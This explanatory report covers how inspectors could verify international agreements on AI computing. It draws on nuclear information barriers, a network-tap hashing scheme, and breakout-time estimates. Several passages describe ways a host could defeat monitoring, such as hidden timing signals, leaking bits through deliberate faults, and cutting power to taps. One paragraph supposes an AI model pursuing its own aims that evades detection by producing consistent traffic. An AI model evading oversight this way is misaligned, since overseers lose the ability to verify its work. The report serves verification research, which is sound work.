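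The rest of the visit would use managed access. The host would move its customers' work off each chosen tray and cut the power, which clears the working memory. It could remove storage drives and cover screens, customers' names and any cabling that the agreement does not limit. Both sides would have to agree on the covers in advance, since a cover large enough to hide a customer's name might also hide a server.

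If a room is too sensitive to enter, for instance because an intelligence service uses it, the host could offer other evidence. If the only power line into the room can carry only 100 kW, the room can run little more than one modern AI rack, whose GPUs alone draw about 86 kW. Inspectors could measure the line and the cooling pipes from the corridor and watch the door. For a larger room, the host could bring randomly chosen trays out to a neutral room for testing.

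Inspectors would still learn the site's location and roughly how much computing power it has. Baker points out that nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear power plants.

### Who would inspect

Inspectors from a treaty partner have the strongest motive to find cheating, but the host would also suspect them most of spying. The US government, for example, wants to know how good Chinese chips are, so China would have reason to suspect American inspectors in its data centres.

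An international body could apply the same rules to every country, and countries would let its inspectors in more readily. But it would need money, technical staff and a governing board, and its members might disagree about how to respond to a violation. The current US government would probably not support one. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

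A resident team, like the American monitors at Votkinsk, could handle the daily repairs that a visiting team would miss. It would make sense only at the largest sites, and monitors who work beside the host's staff for years may become reluctant to accuse them.

Private auditors are the most practical choice for domestic regulation, because they already visit companies' premises and could start under existing contracts. But they depend on their clients, and a host may try to win them over, as a buyer allegedly did with Supermicro's auditor. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing and paying the auditors itself, rotating them, and repeating some of their visits. A foreign government would still have little reason to accept their reports without watching some of the work.

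Reciprocal inspection teams with a few resident inspectors look like the best fit for two rival powers, since each side could then trust its own people's findings.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

Washington and Beijing have not agreed to anything of this kind. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither measure includes any means of verification or enforcement, and classes both as confidence-building rather than arms control.

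The November summit in Shenzhen added little on this point. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said beforehand that the dialogue would cover best practices for testing advanced models, human control and alerts about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it. Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on their content, timing or application.

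The incident channel could still become useful to inspectors. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A joint commission on broken seals would have similar needs. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow.

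Baker's history of nuclear inspection gives some reason to expect inspections to expand over time. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and governments at the time would have considered unannounced visits an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. For AI, a comparable first step would be for each country to admit the other's inspectors to one commercial data centre. Baker also found that the IAEA's members adopted changes faster when a majority vote was enough than when every country had to ratify them. A first agreement on data centres could therefore let a joint commission revise the inspection procedures without a new treaty.

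## Can rival parties rely on the same monitoring equipment?

Inspectors of a data centre would need seal readers, cameras and a computer to send attestation challenges to the chips. This equipment would operate inside the host's building and close to the host's secrets, so each side would have a reason to distrust it. Researchers trying to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads worked on this problem for decades. Their experience matters for AI because an attestation chip is also monitoring equipment.

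### What each side fears

The inspector fears that the host has altered a monitoring device to report compliance whatever it measures, while the host fears that the device will record secrets that then leave the building. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call the inspector's checks authentication and the host's checks certification. They consider it relatively straightforward to satisfy either side alone. Satisfying both is harder, because each typically wants to be the last to examine the device in private. If the host keeps it overnight, for example, the inspector cannot be sure that it is unchanged.

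The inspector can't protect the device by keeping its design secret. Johnston and Maerli point out that a host can insist on understanding and approving any monitoring equipment that enters its nuclear sites, out of concern for safety and espionage. Learning how the equipment works helps the host look for ways to deceive it. The host may also insist that its own staff fit the seals, so that foreigners don't handle its containers.

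### Information barriers

New START inspectors never took radiation readings from a warhead, because the readings could reveal its design. An information barrier would let inspectors measure a warhead without seeing the readings. A computer inside a shielded cabinet compares the measurement with agreed thresholds and switches on a green or red light. The system should keep no secret data after it is turned off.

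The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to monitor plutonium from weapons that the two countries no longer needed. Their system tested three properties:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The plutonium is weapons-grade, meaning that it contains at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239.
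- Its mass is above a minimum that the parties set for each site.

Suppose the minimum is 2 kg and a container holds 4 kg. The inspector sees a green light and learns that the container holds more than 2 kg, but not how much more. If the inspector could change the threshold and measure again, three readings would narrow a mass between 0 and 8 kg down to a 1 kg range. The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance.

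The barrier also hides the evidence that could expose a rigged device. From the outside, a working system looks the same as one rigged to always show a green light. MacArthur and colleagues note that a barrier that protects the host's secrets also keeps the inspector from seeing information that would confirm the host's declaration.

### Choosing a device at random

Part of the solution is to build a device that both sides can understand. MacArthur and colleagues recommend simple designs with few functions, and documentation so complete that an outsider could build a copy. Neither side should be allowed to add a part that the other does not fully understand. Most of their design principles serve both the host and the inspector.

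To deal with the question of who examines the device last, they propose the following procedure:

1. The two sides develop the device together, and each keeps a reference copy.
2. The host examines several finished copies in private.
3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Both sides put their seals on the remaining copies, which serve as spares.
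4. The inspector's laboratory takes apart the copies it received and compares them with the design.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host has examined every copy, and the ones that leave the country have never been near a warhead. The inspector cannot examine the copy chosen for use in private, but the host could not know in advance which copy that would be. Suppose the host has altered two of ten copies and the inspector takes three home at random. There is a 53% chance that at least one altered copy goes to the laboratory, and only a 13% chance that all three are sound while the inspector uses an altered one. The host could not raise that 13% by altering a different number of copies.

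These odds assume that the laboratory would recognise an altered copy. Random choice also does not protect against a flaw that every copy shares. Both sides must guard the devices continuously, the host from its private examination onward and the inspector from the moment of choosing. This joint custody is similar to the New START rule that neither side could enter the detector storeroom alone.

### What the joint trials achieved

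The Trilateral Initiative's experts held almost 200 meetings and demonstrated a prototype information barrier. They concluded that the IAEA could verify any form of plutonium in nuclear facilities without learning weapons secrets, but they did little work on uranium. The United States and Russia ended the project without putting the system into use. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium weapon cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into 2 kg balls first, and new administrations in both countries had other priorities.

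The experts had also not settled how the IAEA would know that its equipment was sound. If the IAEA built the system, the two states might need 18 months to review it. The experts preferred to have the states build several copies, so that the IAEA could take one away for examination and seal the others. They had not decided what would happen if a measurement looked wrong.

Britain and Norway began developing a simple, fairly cheap information barrier in 2007. In December 2008 a British team visited mock-up facilities in Norway, playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The exercise let the two countries practise the procedures, but they are allies and used no real warhead, so it is weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

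According to MacArthur and colleagues, a project called AVNG had partly demonstrated joint development by 2012. They thought the practical side of random selection was still poorly understood, and they knew of no comprehensive study of the tests a host might allow on site. The best test would use plutonium of a known mass that the inspector trusted, but the host would own the plutonium. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the plutonium's signal, but this would not test the detectors.

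Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides trust, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. He cites a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. This conclusion favors his own design, which avoids shared processors, but there is a good technical reason for it. A test shows only how a device responds to the inputs tried, and a hidden function might respond only to one particular 64-bit number. Trying every such number at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. Examining the circuit might also miss the function if a foundry had altered only the doping.

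The precedents Cankaya cites are deliberately simple systems. One, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on hardware that both sides can inspect. Another, TRIS, uses custom circuits for a single logical operation. Both are meant to give inspectors a verdict without revealing the underlying measurements.

### The attestation chip as shared equipment

An attestation chip raises the same two fears, because one side's suppliers may have made it while the other side holds it. Each side's risks therefore depend on both who made the chip and who holds it. The chip is also far more complex than a warhead detector.

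| Inspection | What the inspector would fear from the chips | What the host would fear from them |
|---|---|---|
| Americans inspect American chips in China | The owner has copied keys or altered chips | Hidden functions that leak data or switch the chips off |
| Chinese inspect American chips in the United States | The same, and a manufacturer that helps the owner cheat | Little, since its own side designed them |
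| Americans inspect Chinese chips in China | The same, and a manufacturer that helps the owner cheat | Little, since its own side designed them |

Attestation is most useful to American inspectors checking American chips abroad, because the manufacturer and the owner are less likely to work together to deceive them. If each country uses its own chips, the host's side controls both the chip design and the building where the chips are kept. The inspector would then have to rely on a device whose inner workings they can't verify, which the warhead researchers wanted to avoid.

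Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* partly addresses the problem of copied keys by identifying a GPU from its hardware characteristics rather than from a stored key that an owner might extract. The method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests, but it would need testing on far more chips and would not reveal a hidden function.

### Cankaya's alternative

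Cankaya's 2026 working draft proposes that each side use its own processors instead of ones that both trust. The only equipment both would need to trust is simple optical parts and enclosures. He assumes that the host may be a government working with all its domestic companies, and that the inspector's government may be trying to steal the host's models. The system records hashes, short fingerprints like those attestation uses for firmware. A hash reveals almost nothing about the data, but if the data were later changed, it would no longer match the hash.

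1. The host groups its servers into units, and the inspector's network tap sits on the only data connection between each unit and the outside. A unit that runs finished models might contain a few hundred chips.
2. A customer's question enters through this connection and the model's answer leaves through it. The tap divides everything that passes into blocks and computes a hash of each, without interpreting the contents.
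3. The tap sends out only the hashes, over an optical fibre. A splitter gives the host a copy of the signal, and the host recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to check that nothing else has left.
4. Both sides store the hashes. The host keeps the traffic itself, with a log of the job that each block belongs to.
5. Later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random and asks the host to account for them.
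6. The host feeds the original data into an isolated computer room on its own site. The host, the inspector and a third party each have a small cluster of computers there, built from parts that they chose themselves.
7. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also tests whether the job followed the rules, for instance by using an approved model.
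8. If the clusters agree, a short result leaves the room over a split fibre, so both sides receive the same message. When there is no problem, the message may contain nothing but the hashes that the inspector asked about.

The records are small compared with the traffic. If the tap computed a 32-byte hash for every megabyte, a petabyte of traffic would produce 32 gigabytes of hashes. The inspector could also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating host would have to anticipate detection methods that do not exist yet.

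A host fails the check if it cannot supply data that matches a hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false log or a technical fault. If the clusters produce different results, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya would therefore have a small trusted processor give the fast chip a job's inputs but not the answer the host recorded. The small processor then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. Because a rigged chip never receives the recorded answer, it can't fake a match.

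The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres with their cores fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The other parts that both sides must inspect are the one-way links and enclosures. If a proper check would destroy a part, either side could take it to a laboratory and put a spare in its place. Cankaya describes this approach in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* as placing the root of trust in physics.

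The host still has to worry about messages hidden in the tap's light signal, for example through tiny changes in timing. It would therefore convert the signal to electricity and back to light before it leaves the site, and could send it on at random intervals. A second splitter returns a copy to the inspector's device, which checks that the host has not changed any hashes.

The inspector's computers could still leak a little information by deliberately giving a wrong result, which blocks the message. Each such fault could convey one bit, so 128 faults would be enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. The two sides would have to agree to allow far fewer.

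### What guards, cameras and seals still have to do

Cankaya's scheme requires inspectors to watch the building but not to understand the AI chips. The American monitors outside the missile factory at Votkinsk had a similar job, but data can leave a building in many more ways than a missile can.

Beyond the doors, devices and tap cables, Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter and of suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. The sensors would send the inspector's side only an alarm. Inspectors would check random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals, and confirm who made each device. To reduce the risk of spying or bribery, the host could require inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

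Even after an inspection, he would never trust certain things, including any processor that the relying side's own country did not make and assemble, and foreign software that nobody can formally prove correct. Few countries could meet the processor requirement for modern chips, and even the H100 is made by a Taiwanese company. This is another reason to keep the trusted processors small.

Guards and shielding would not stop every hidden signal. Cankaya considers keeping secret communication below kilobits per second much more achievable than eliminating it. At one kilobit per second, a host would need about 250 years to send out a one-terabyte model, but it could send out almost 11 megabytes of text a day, or nearly two million words. The limit would therefore hinder a hidden training run more than forbidden use of a model that produces short, valuable answers.

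A host could also practise attacks in private on a replica of the whole system. It would still have to get past every safeguard on the real system, but recruiting the guards could weaken several safeguards at once.

### Objections from readers

Cankaya published the draft online to invite criticism, and one reader argued that exact reruns would be a huge burden. Computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An exact rerun therefore depends on every library and piece of custom code behaving as it did originally, and the reader warned that any update might break this. Honest companies might move their work to unmonitored chips to avoid the trouble.

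Cankaya replied that repeated runs of finished models normally give identical results under fixed conditions. In his tests, the only cause of true variation was operations that finish in an unpredictable order. The host would record the chip type, the model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training, where each step depends on the steps before it. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and relying on audits of them until methods for checking training are ready. Until then, an agreement to limit training could not depend on his system.

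False alarms are a more serious objection. Whether a job used an approved model is a clear question, but deciding whether an answer helped with fraud or a weapon takes judgement, which Cankaya would leave to AI agents. If they screened 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly flagged 0.1%, they would raise ten false alarms daily. Two readers feared that a cheating host could hide violations among these until inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously. Cankaya says in the draft that the parties need a procedure for deciding between error and malice, but does not supply one. The system would therefore be more convincing for checking a rule about which models may run than one about how they are used.

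An AI model pursuing its own aims could produce traffic that matches every hash and reruns correctly, and the threat of detection might not deter it. Cankaya's scheme treats governments and companies as the only opponents, so it gives no special protection against such a model.

When readers asked about training runs spread over several data centres, Cankaya said he would monitor each site separately and tap randomly chosen links between them, although he expects future sites to be large enough to make this unnecessary. He agreed with a reader that the scheme needs reliable chip tracking to rule out secret data centres, but left that problem outside his scope.

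*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that may be less affected by inexact reruns. The inspector's device records commitments (hashes or something similar) to encrypted traffic, and the host must later show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. Any unpredicted part of the output might contain a hidden message. If a unit produced a million tokens (pieces of text) a second and 0.01 bits of each remained unexplained, it could send at most 10 kilobits of hidden data a second.

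### Attestation as one layer of six

Baker and colleagues' plan combines attestation with other evidence. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and covers rules for the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. The plan's six layers have different strengths and weaknesses.

| Layer | Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what the chip ran | The most direct view of the chip's work | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems |
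| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with declared work | Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and similar readings, with partial reruns of declared work | Inspectors could add them to existing sites | Needs a separate computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Needs little new technology | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
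| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Has precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence work | Information from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | A country can do it alone | Hard for others to verify, and more hostile |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They expect the chip, tap and sensor layers to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress, while the staff-based layers need relatively little preparation. In the near term, attestation would therefore supplement people and physical checks, even though chip security could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

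Cankaya builds mainly on the network-tap layer. He argues that totals such as the amount of computation in a training run are little help in checking whether a host followed rules on particular models or uses, so he also wants evidence that can identify each run of a model. This detail would support more kinds of rule but would require more equipment near the host's secrets.

The six layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors could depend on the same guards, and both may need a small computer cluster that the two sides trust. One corrupt team could undermine both the taps and the sensors. Whistleblowers and interviews fail for different reasons, so they would add more to a system of taps than another electronic device guarded by the same people would.

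### Working parts and missing ones

Many parts of Cankaya's scheme already exist separately. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to tap and record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. But that system does not have to withstand a hostile government that owns the building.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information barriers | Prototypes for plutonium and radioactive sources | Routine use by rival governments on real warheads |
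| Network taps | Commercial products for finance, security and telecoms | A tested version for two governments that distrust each other |
| Fast hashing | Research designs for programmable chips | A commercial product, as far as Cankaya knows |
| Removal of hidden signals from traffic | A Rice University prototype on a programmable switch | A version in fixed circuits |
| Exact reruns | Cankaya's proof of concept on a small language model | Efficient software, and a method for training |
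| Shielding | Standards for secure rooms | Cheap enclosures and power filters for whole data centres |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper by Cankaya and four colleagues, specifies the tap's architecture. Cankaya says the system of processors checking one another still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million.

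Zero-knowledge proofs might one day remove the need for the isolated computer room. These proofs show that a computation produced a given result without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one older GPU to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the site's work broke the rules. But Cankaya's example assumes 17 billion requests a day, so there could still be almost five million forbidden ones. Longer audits would reduce that number, while proofs for larger models would take more computation.

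Cankaya also leaves open how to install the taps securely and supply them with power. The host controls the building's electricity, so it could interrupt the monitoring and blame a power failure.

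## Where does the comparison with nuclear material break down?

A host would gain little by cutting the power to the cameras in a uranium store, because inspectors could weigh the uranium afterwards. If the host instead cut the power to the network taps in a data centre, it could run any program until the power came back, without leaving inspectors any material to weigh.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics cited in the review object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. How much each difference matters depends on what an agreement limits.

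### Measuring again

Inspectors who measure nuclear material can learn about its past as well as what is there now. Baker notes that the IAEA's first inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Plutonium changes at a known rate as it ages, so samples helped show when workers had separated it.

A GPU keeps no trace of its earlier work comparable to the traces nuclear material leaves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical evidence to distinguish permitted from forbidden computation. The weights of a forbidden model would survive, but a technician could carry out a terabyte of them on a pocket-sized drive.

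Inspectors could still work out how much the host might have done, because a chip can do only so much in an hour. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations (additions and multiplications) a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. If monitoring failed for a week at a site with 100,000 H100s, the host could have carried out

100,000 × 7 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

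The host could have done more than twice the 10²⁵ operations that week at which the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Electricity records could lower that maximum. If the site had drawn only a sixth of its usual power that week, the host could have done roughly a sixth of the work, which is below the threshold. But a government that was cheating could also alter the power company's records.

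The IAEA can recover from some interruptions in inspection, as it might in Iran if inspectors regained access. Under a rule about AI training, inspectors could learn what work was done during an interruption only from records made at the time, such as the hashes in Cankaya's scheme.

### Possession and use

A cask of spent fuel can stand untouched for decades, while a server runs constantly, needs repairs and can switch programs in seconds. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) build much of their case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* on this difference. They argue that verification designed to count and cap weapons cannot work for AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory".

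The contrast with nuclear inspection is less sharp than some accounts suggest, since the IAEA also has to check use. Baker points out that an operator can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors at an enrichment plant therefore have to find out what the centrifuges produce as well as count them. But rearranging centrifuges takes work that inspectors may notice, and the more highly enriched uranium leaves particles behind, whereas loading another program onto an AI chip takes no such work and leaves no such particles.

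The comparison with nuclear material works better for rules about possessing AI chips than for rules about using them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) separates treaties that limit how many weapons a country may possess, such as New START, from rules about how countries may use them. Inspectors could check a ban on keeping AI chips outside declared sites much as they check uranium. But checking a ban on training a certain kind of model would require devices that record the chips' work, which seals and visits could protect but not replace.

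Switching the chips off would make checking easier again. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcing international AI agreements, concludes that a complete shutdown remains reliable even if monitoring leaves doubts, because the operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. An idle data centre resembles a store of sealed casks, and its power line is easy to monitor. Few governments would accept a complete shutdown outside an emergency.

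### Signals from a distance

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation and chips do not, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives as a reason diverted chips would be harder to detect. Nuclear inspectors can use radiation to confirm what is inside a container, and the radioactive particles that escape during processing can reveal undeclared work.

An inspector with access to a chip can check it with an attestation challenge instead of measuring radiation. But Baker found no obvious counterpart in AI to the particles that enrichment scatters, and swabbing a rack of GPUs would reveal nothing about the model they trained.

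Radiation has been less useful for finding secret sites from outside. Highly enriched uranium gives off weak radiation that modest shielding can hide, and inspectors learned of most undeclared plants from intelligence tips. A search for secret data centres would face much the same difficulty.

Searchers could also look for electricity use and heat, but ordinary data centres have both. According to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, and many existing data centres have that much capacity. They think a state could even covertly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over many sites, though not easily. The newest chips' liquid cooling might reveal some sites. But chips do more work per watt each year, so the same amount of computing gets harder to find.

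Nuclear inspectors faced a similar change when uranium enrichment became easier to hide. The gaseous diffusion plants of the early Cold War were enormous and used roughly 50 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges do for the same work. Centrifuges made it practical to put a plant inside a mountain, as Iran did at Fordow. The IAEA has never fully solved the problem of detecting hidden enrichment plants, and hidden clusters of chips are a harder version of it.

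### A significant quantity of computing

The IAEA bases its detection goals on estimates of the significant quantity, which is roughly one bomb's worth of material, and the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. It estimates the conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for irradiated fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It aims to detect a diversion within a month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for irradiated fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

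*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a similar idea for AI, "breakout time", meaning how long an actor would need to carry out a particular forbidden activity. It leaves the estimates to future research, including how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip as good as the H100 and how long a state would need to build a covert data centre.

For a state that already has the chips, breakout time is mostly the length of the training run:

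t = C ÷ (N × r)

C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, and r is the number of operations one chip completes in a day, about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ for an H100 at 40% of its peak.

| Operations in the run | 16 H100s | 5,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (European threshold) | 50 years | 58 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 500 years | 19 months | 29 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 years | almost 5 years | 87 days |

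The last row is close to a leading run by recent standards. O'Gara and colleagues reported in 2025 that such runs typically used more than 100,000 H100s, and newer runs are probably larger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats the training that 16 H100s could do in a realistic time as probably acceptable. In a year, 16 H100s would complete about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the European threshold.

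Suppose the parties chose 10²⁶ operations as their significant quantity and wanted to catch a violation by the halfway point. They would have about two weeks at a declared site with 100,000 H100s, and more than nine months for a hidden cluster of 5,000. Periodic visits could not reliably meet the two-week deadline, so the large site would need continuous records. Inspectors could spend longer searching for small hidden clusters, but they would have to locate them first.

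This calculation gives the parties a goal for today's methods, but the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in about two years. The IAEA's quantities have barely changed in decades, and the amount of material a bomb-maker needs does not fall by two-thirds every year. The quantities are not purely a matter of physics, though. Some American critics have argued since the 1990s that a skilled designer would need much less than the 8 kg of plutonium the IAEA assumes.

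A developer could also stay under a limit on training and still get a stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four ways, from work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- improve an existing model with a small amount of extra training
- transfer abilities from a larger model
- enlarge a model after its first training run
- spend more computing when the model answers questions

A treaty would therefore need a way to revise its limit every year or so. A lower limit would also make hidden chips matter more. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable as the limit falls, while controlling known facilities stays feasible because inspectors monitor each chip there individually.

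### After the model exists

A state that diverts plutonium still has to build a weapon, and other governments can try to seize or destroy the material. A finished model, by contrast, can be copied to another country within minutes. At 10 gigabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

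Arms control violations can take years to detect. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began to develop the banned missile. He still judged American monitoring plausibly adequate, because five years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. A five-year delay in detecting a forbidden training run would outlast several generations of models.

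Late detection would sometimes still be useful. Serving a copied model to millions of users takes many chips, which inspectors can look for. The other side could also respond by ending the agreement or speeding up its own work. But one terabyte of model weights would fit in the memory of about 13 H100s, so the 16 that the draft treaty would tolerate could run such a model. If one copy in the wrong hands is dangerous enough, for instance because the model can find flaws in other countries' computer systems, detection has to come during training. Daley therefore calls for attestation during the run and a fast procedure for demanding an inspection.

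### Where chips are easier

Chips are easier to track than uranium in some ways. Inspectors can count them exactly, and each GPU has its own cryptographic key and stops working if it is divided. An operator can dissolve uranium, blend it or cast it into another shape, and one kilogram of a batch looks like any other. A copied key makes it harder to tell chips apart, although the owner still has to keep every declared chip available for inspection.

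Few companies can make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make chips with features below 14 nanometres. Baker describes uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities as more spread out. An inspectorate could watch two dozen factories continuously, as American monitors watched one missile plant at Votkinsk. But it would start late, and the concentration may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key parts of AI production has a half-life of five to ten years.

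Chips also lose value faster than nuclear material. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, a hidden stock's share of it would fall from 1% to about 0.1% in three years. Some of the hidden chips would also fail. Meta reported GPU faults at a rate of about 6% a year. At that rate, more than a quarter of the hidden chips would be out of use after five years if every fault were permanent and the owner had no spares. Baker suggests storing retired chips for a set period before destroying them, so that any chip stolen from the scrapyard would already be obsolete.

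This advantage depends on growth in the rest of the world's computing power. If an agreement froze chip production, a hidden stock would keep its share of the total. And if better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds a year, old chips would become more useful to a cheater even as they fell behind new ones.

### Missiles and chemical plants

Like chips and unlike uranium, missiles are separate items with individual identifiers, and their owner keeps them. New START's limits, notifications and random checks could carry over to a cap on the number of chips at a site. The comparison fails when inspectors need to know what an item is used for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned SS-20 from the similar but legal SS-25,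 because the two had different warheads. No instrument can tell which of two identical GPUs is training a forbidden model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this problem more directly because it governs a civilian industry. It bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Phosgene, for example, was used as a weapon in the First World War, but factories may legally make it today as an ingredient of common plastics. Baker counts the convention as one of only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War with provisions for verification.

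The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by danger and commercial use. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of those on the strictest list, such as sarin, and only for purposes such as research and protection. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of chemicals on the loosest list, which includes phosgene, must accept inspections at five days' notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites this arrangement as a precedent. An AI agreement could likewise reserve its strictest checks for the largest clusters and exempt a university's few dozen GPUs.

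Chemical inspectors can also protect trade secrets by setting their instrument to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, so they do not learn the rest of the factory's recipe. This information barrier works in ordinary industry, and data centre inspectors might copy it. However, it relies on chemicals such as sarin having signatures that anybody can look up, and a forbidden training run has no such signature.

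The Chemical Weapons Convention is weakest at finding secret sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons after it joined. A right to inspect suspicious data centres could also go unused.

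| | Nuclear material | Long-range missiles | Industrial chemicals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors mainly check | Amount and enrichment | Number and location | Which chemicals a plant makes | Number and location, and possibly use |
| Civilian use | Electricity, medicine and research | Almost none | Most of the industry | Most of the industry |
| Individual identity | Only for containers and fuel assemblies | Yes | No | Yes |
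| Evidence of past forbidden work | Particles and changed materials | Some, such as signs of test flights | Residues in pipes and waste | None, unless somebody recorded the work |

Biological weapons are a harder case than any of these. Daley draws on a comparison of missile silos and biotechnology by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly for that reason and partly because of political disputes. Daley places large AI clusters between the two, because their buildings and power supplies are visible but one cluster may serve researchers, customers and an intelligence agency.

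### Baker's optimism and its critics

Baker concluded in 2023 that the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI agreements could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors had already managed. This would require researchers to develop a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing private data, and governments to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could strengthen it later. His claim covers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips.

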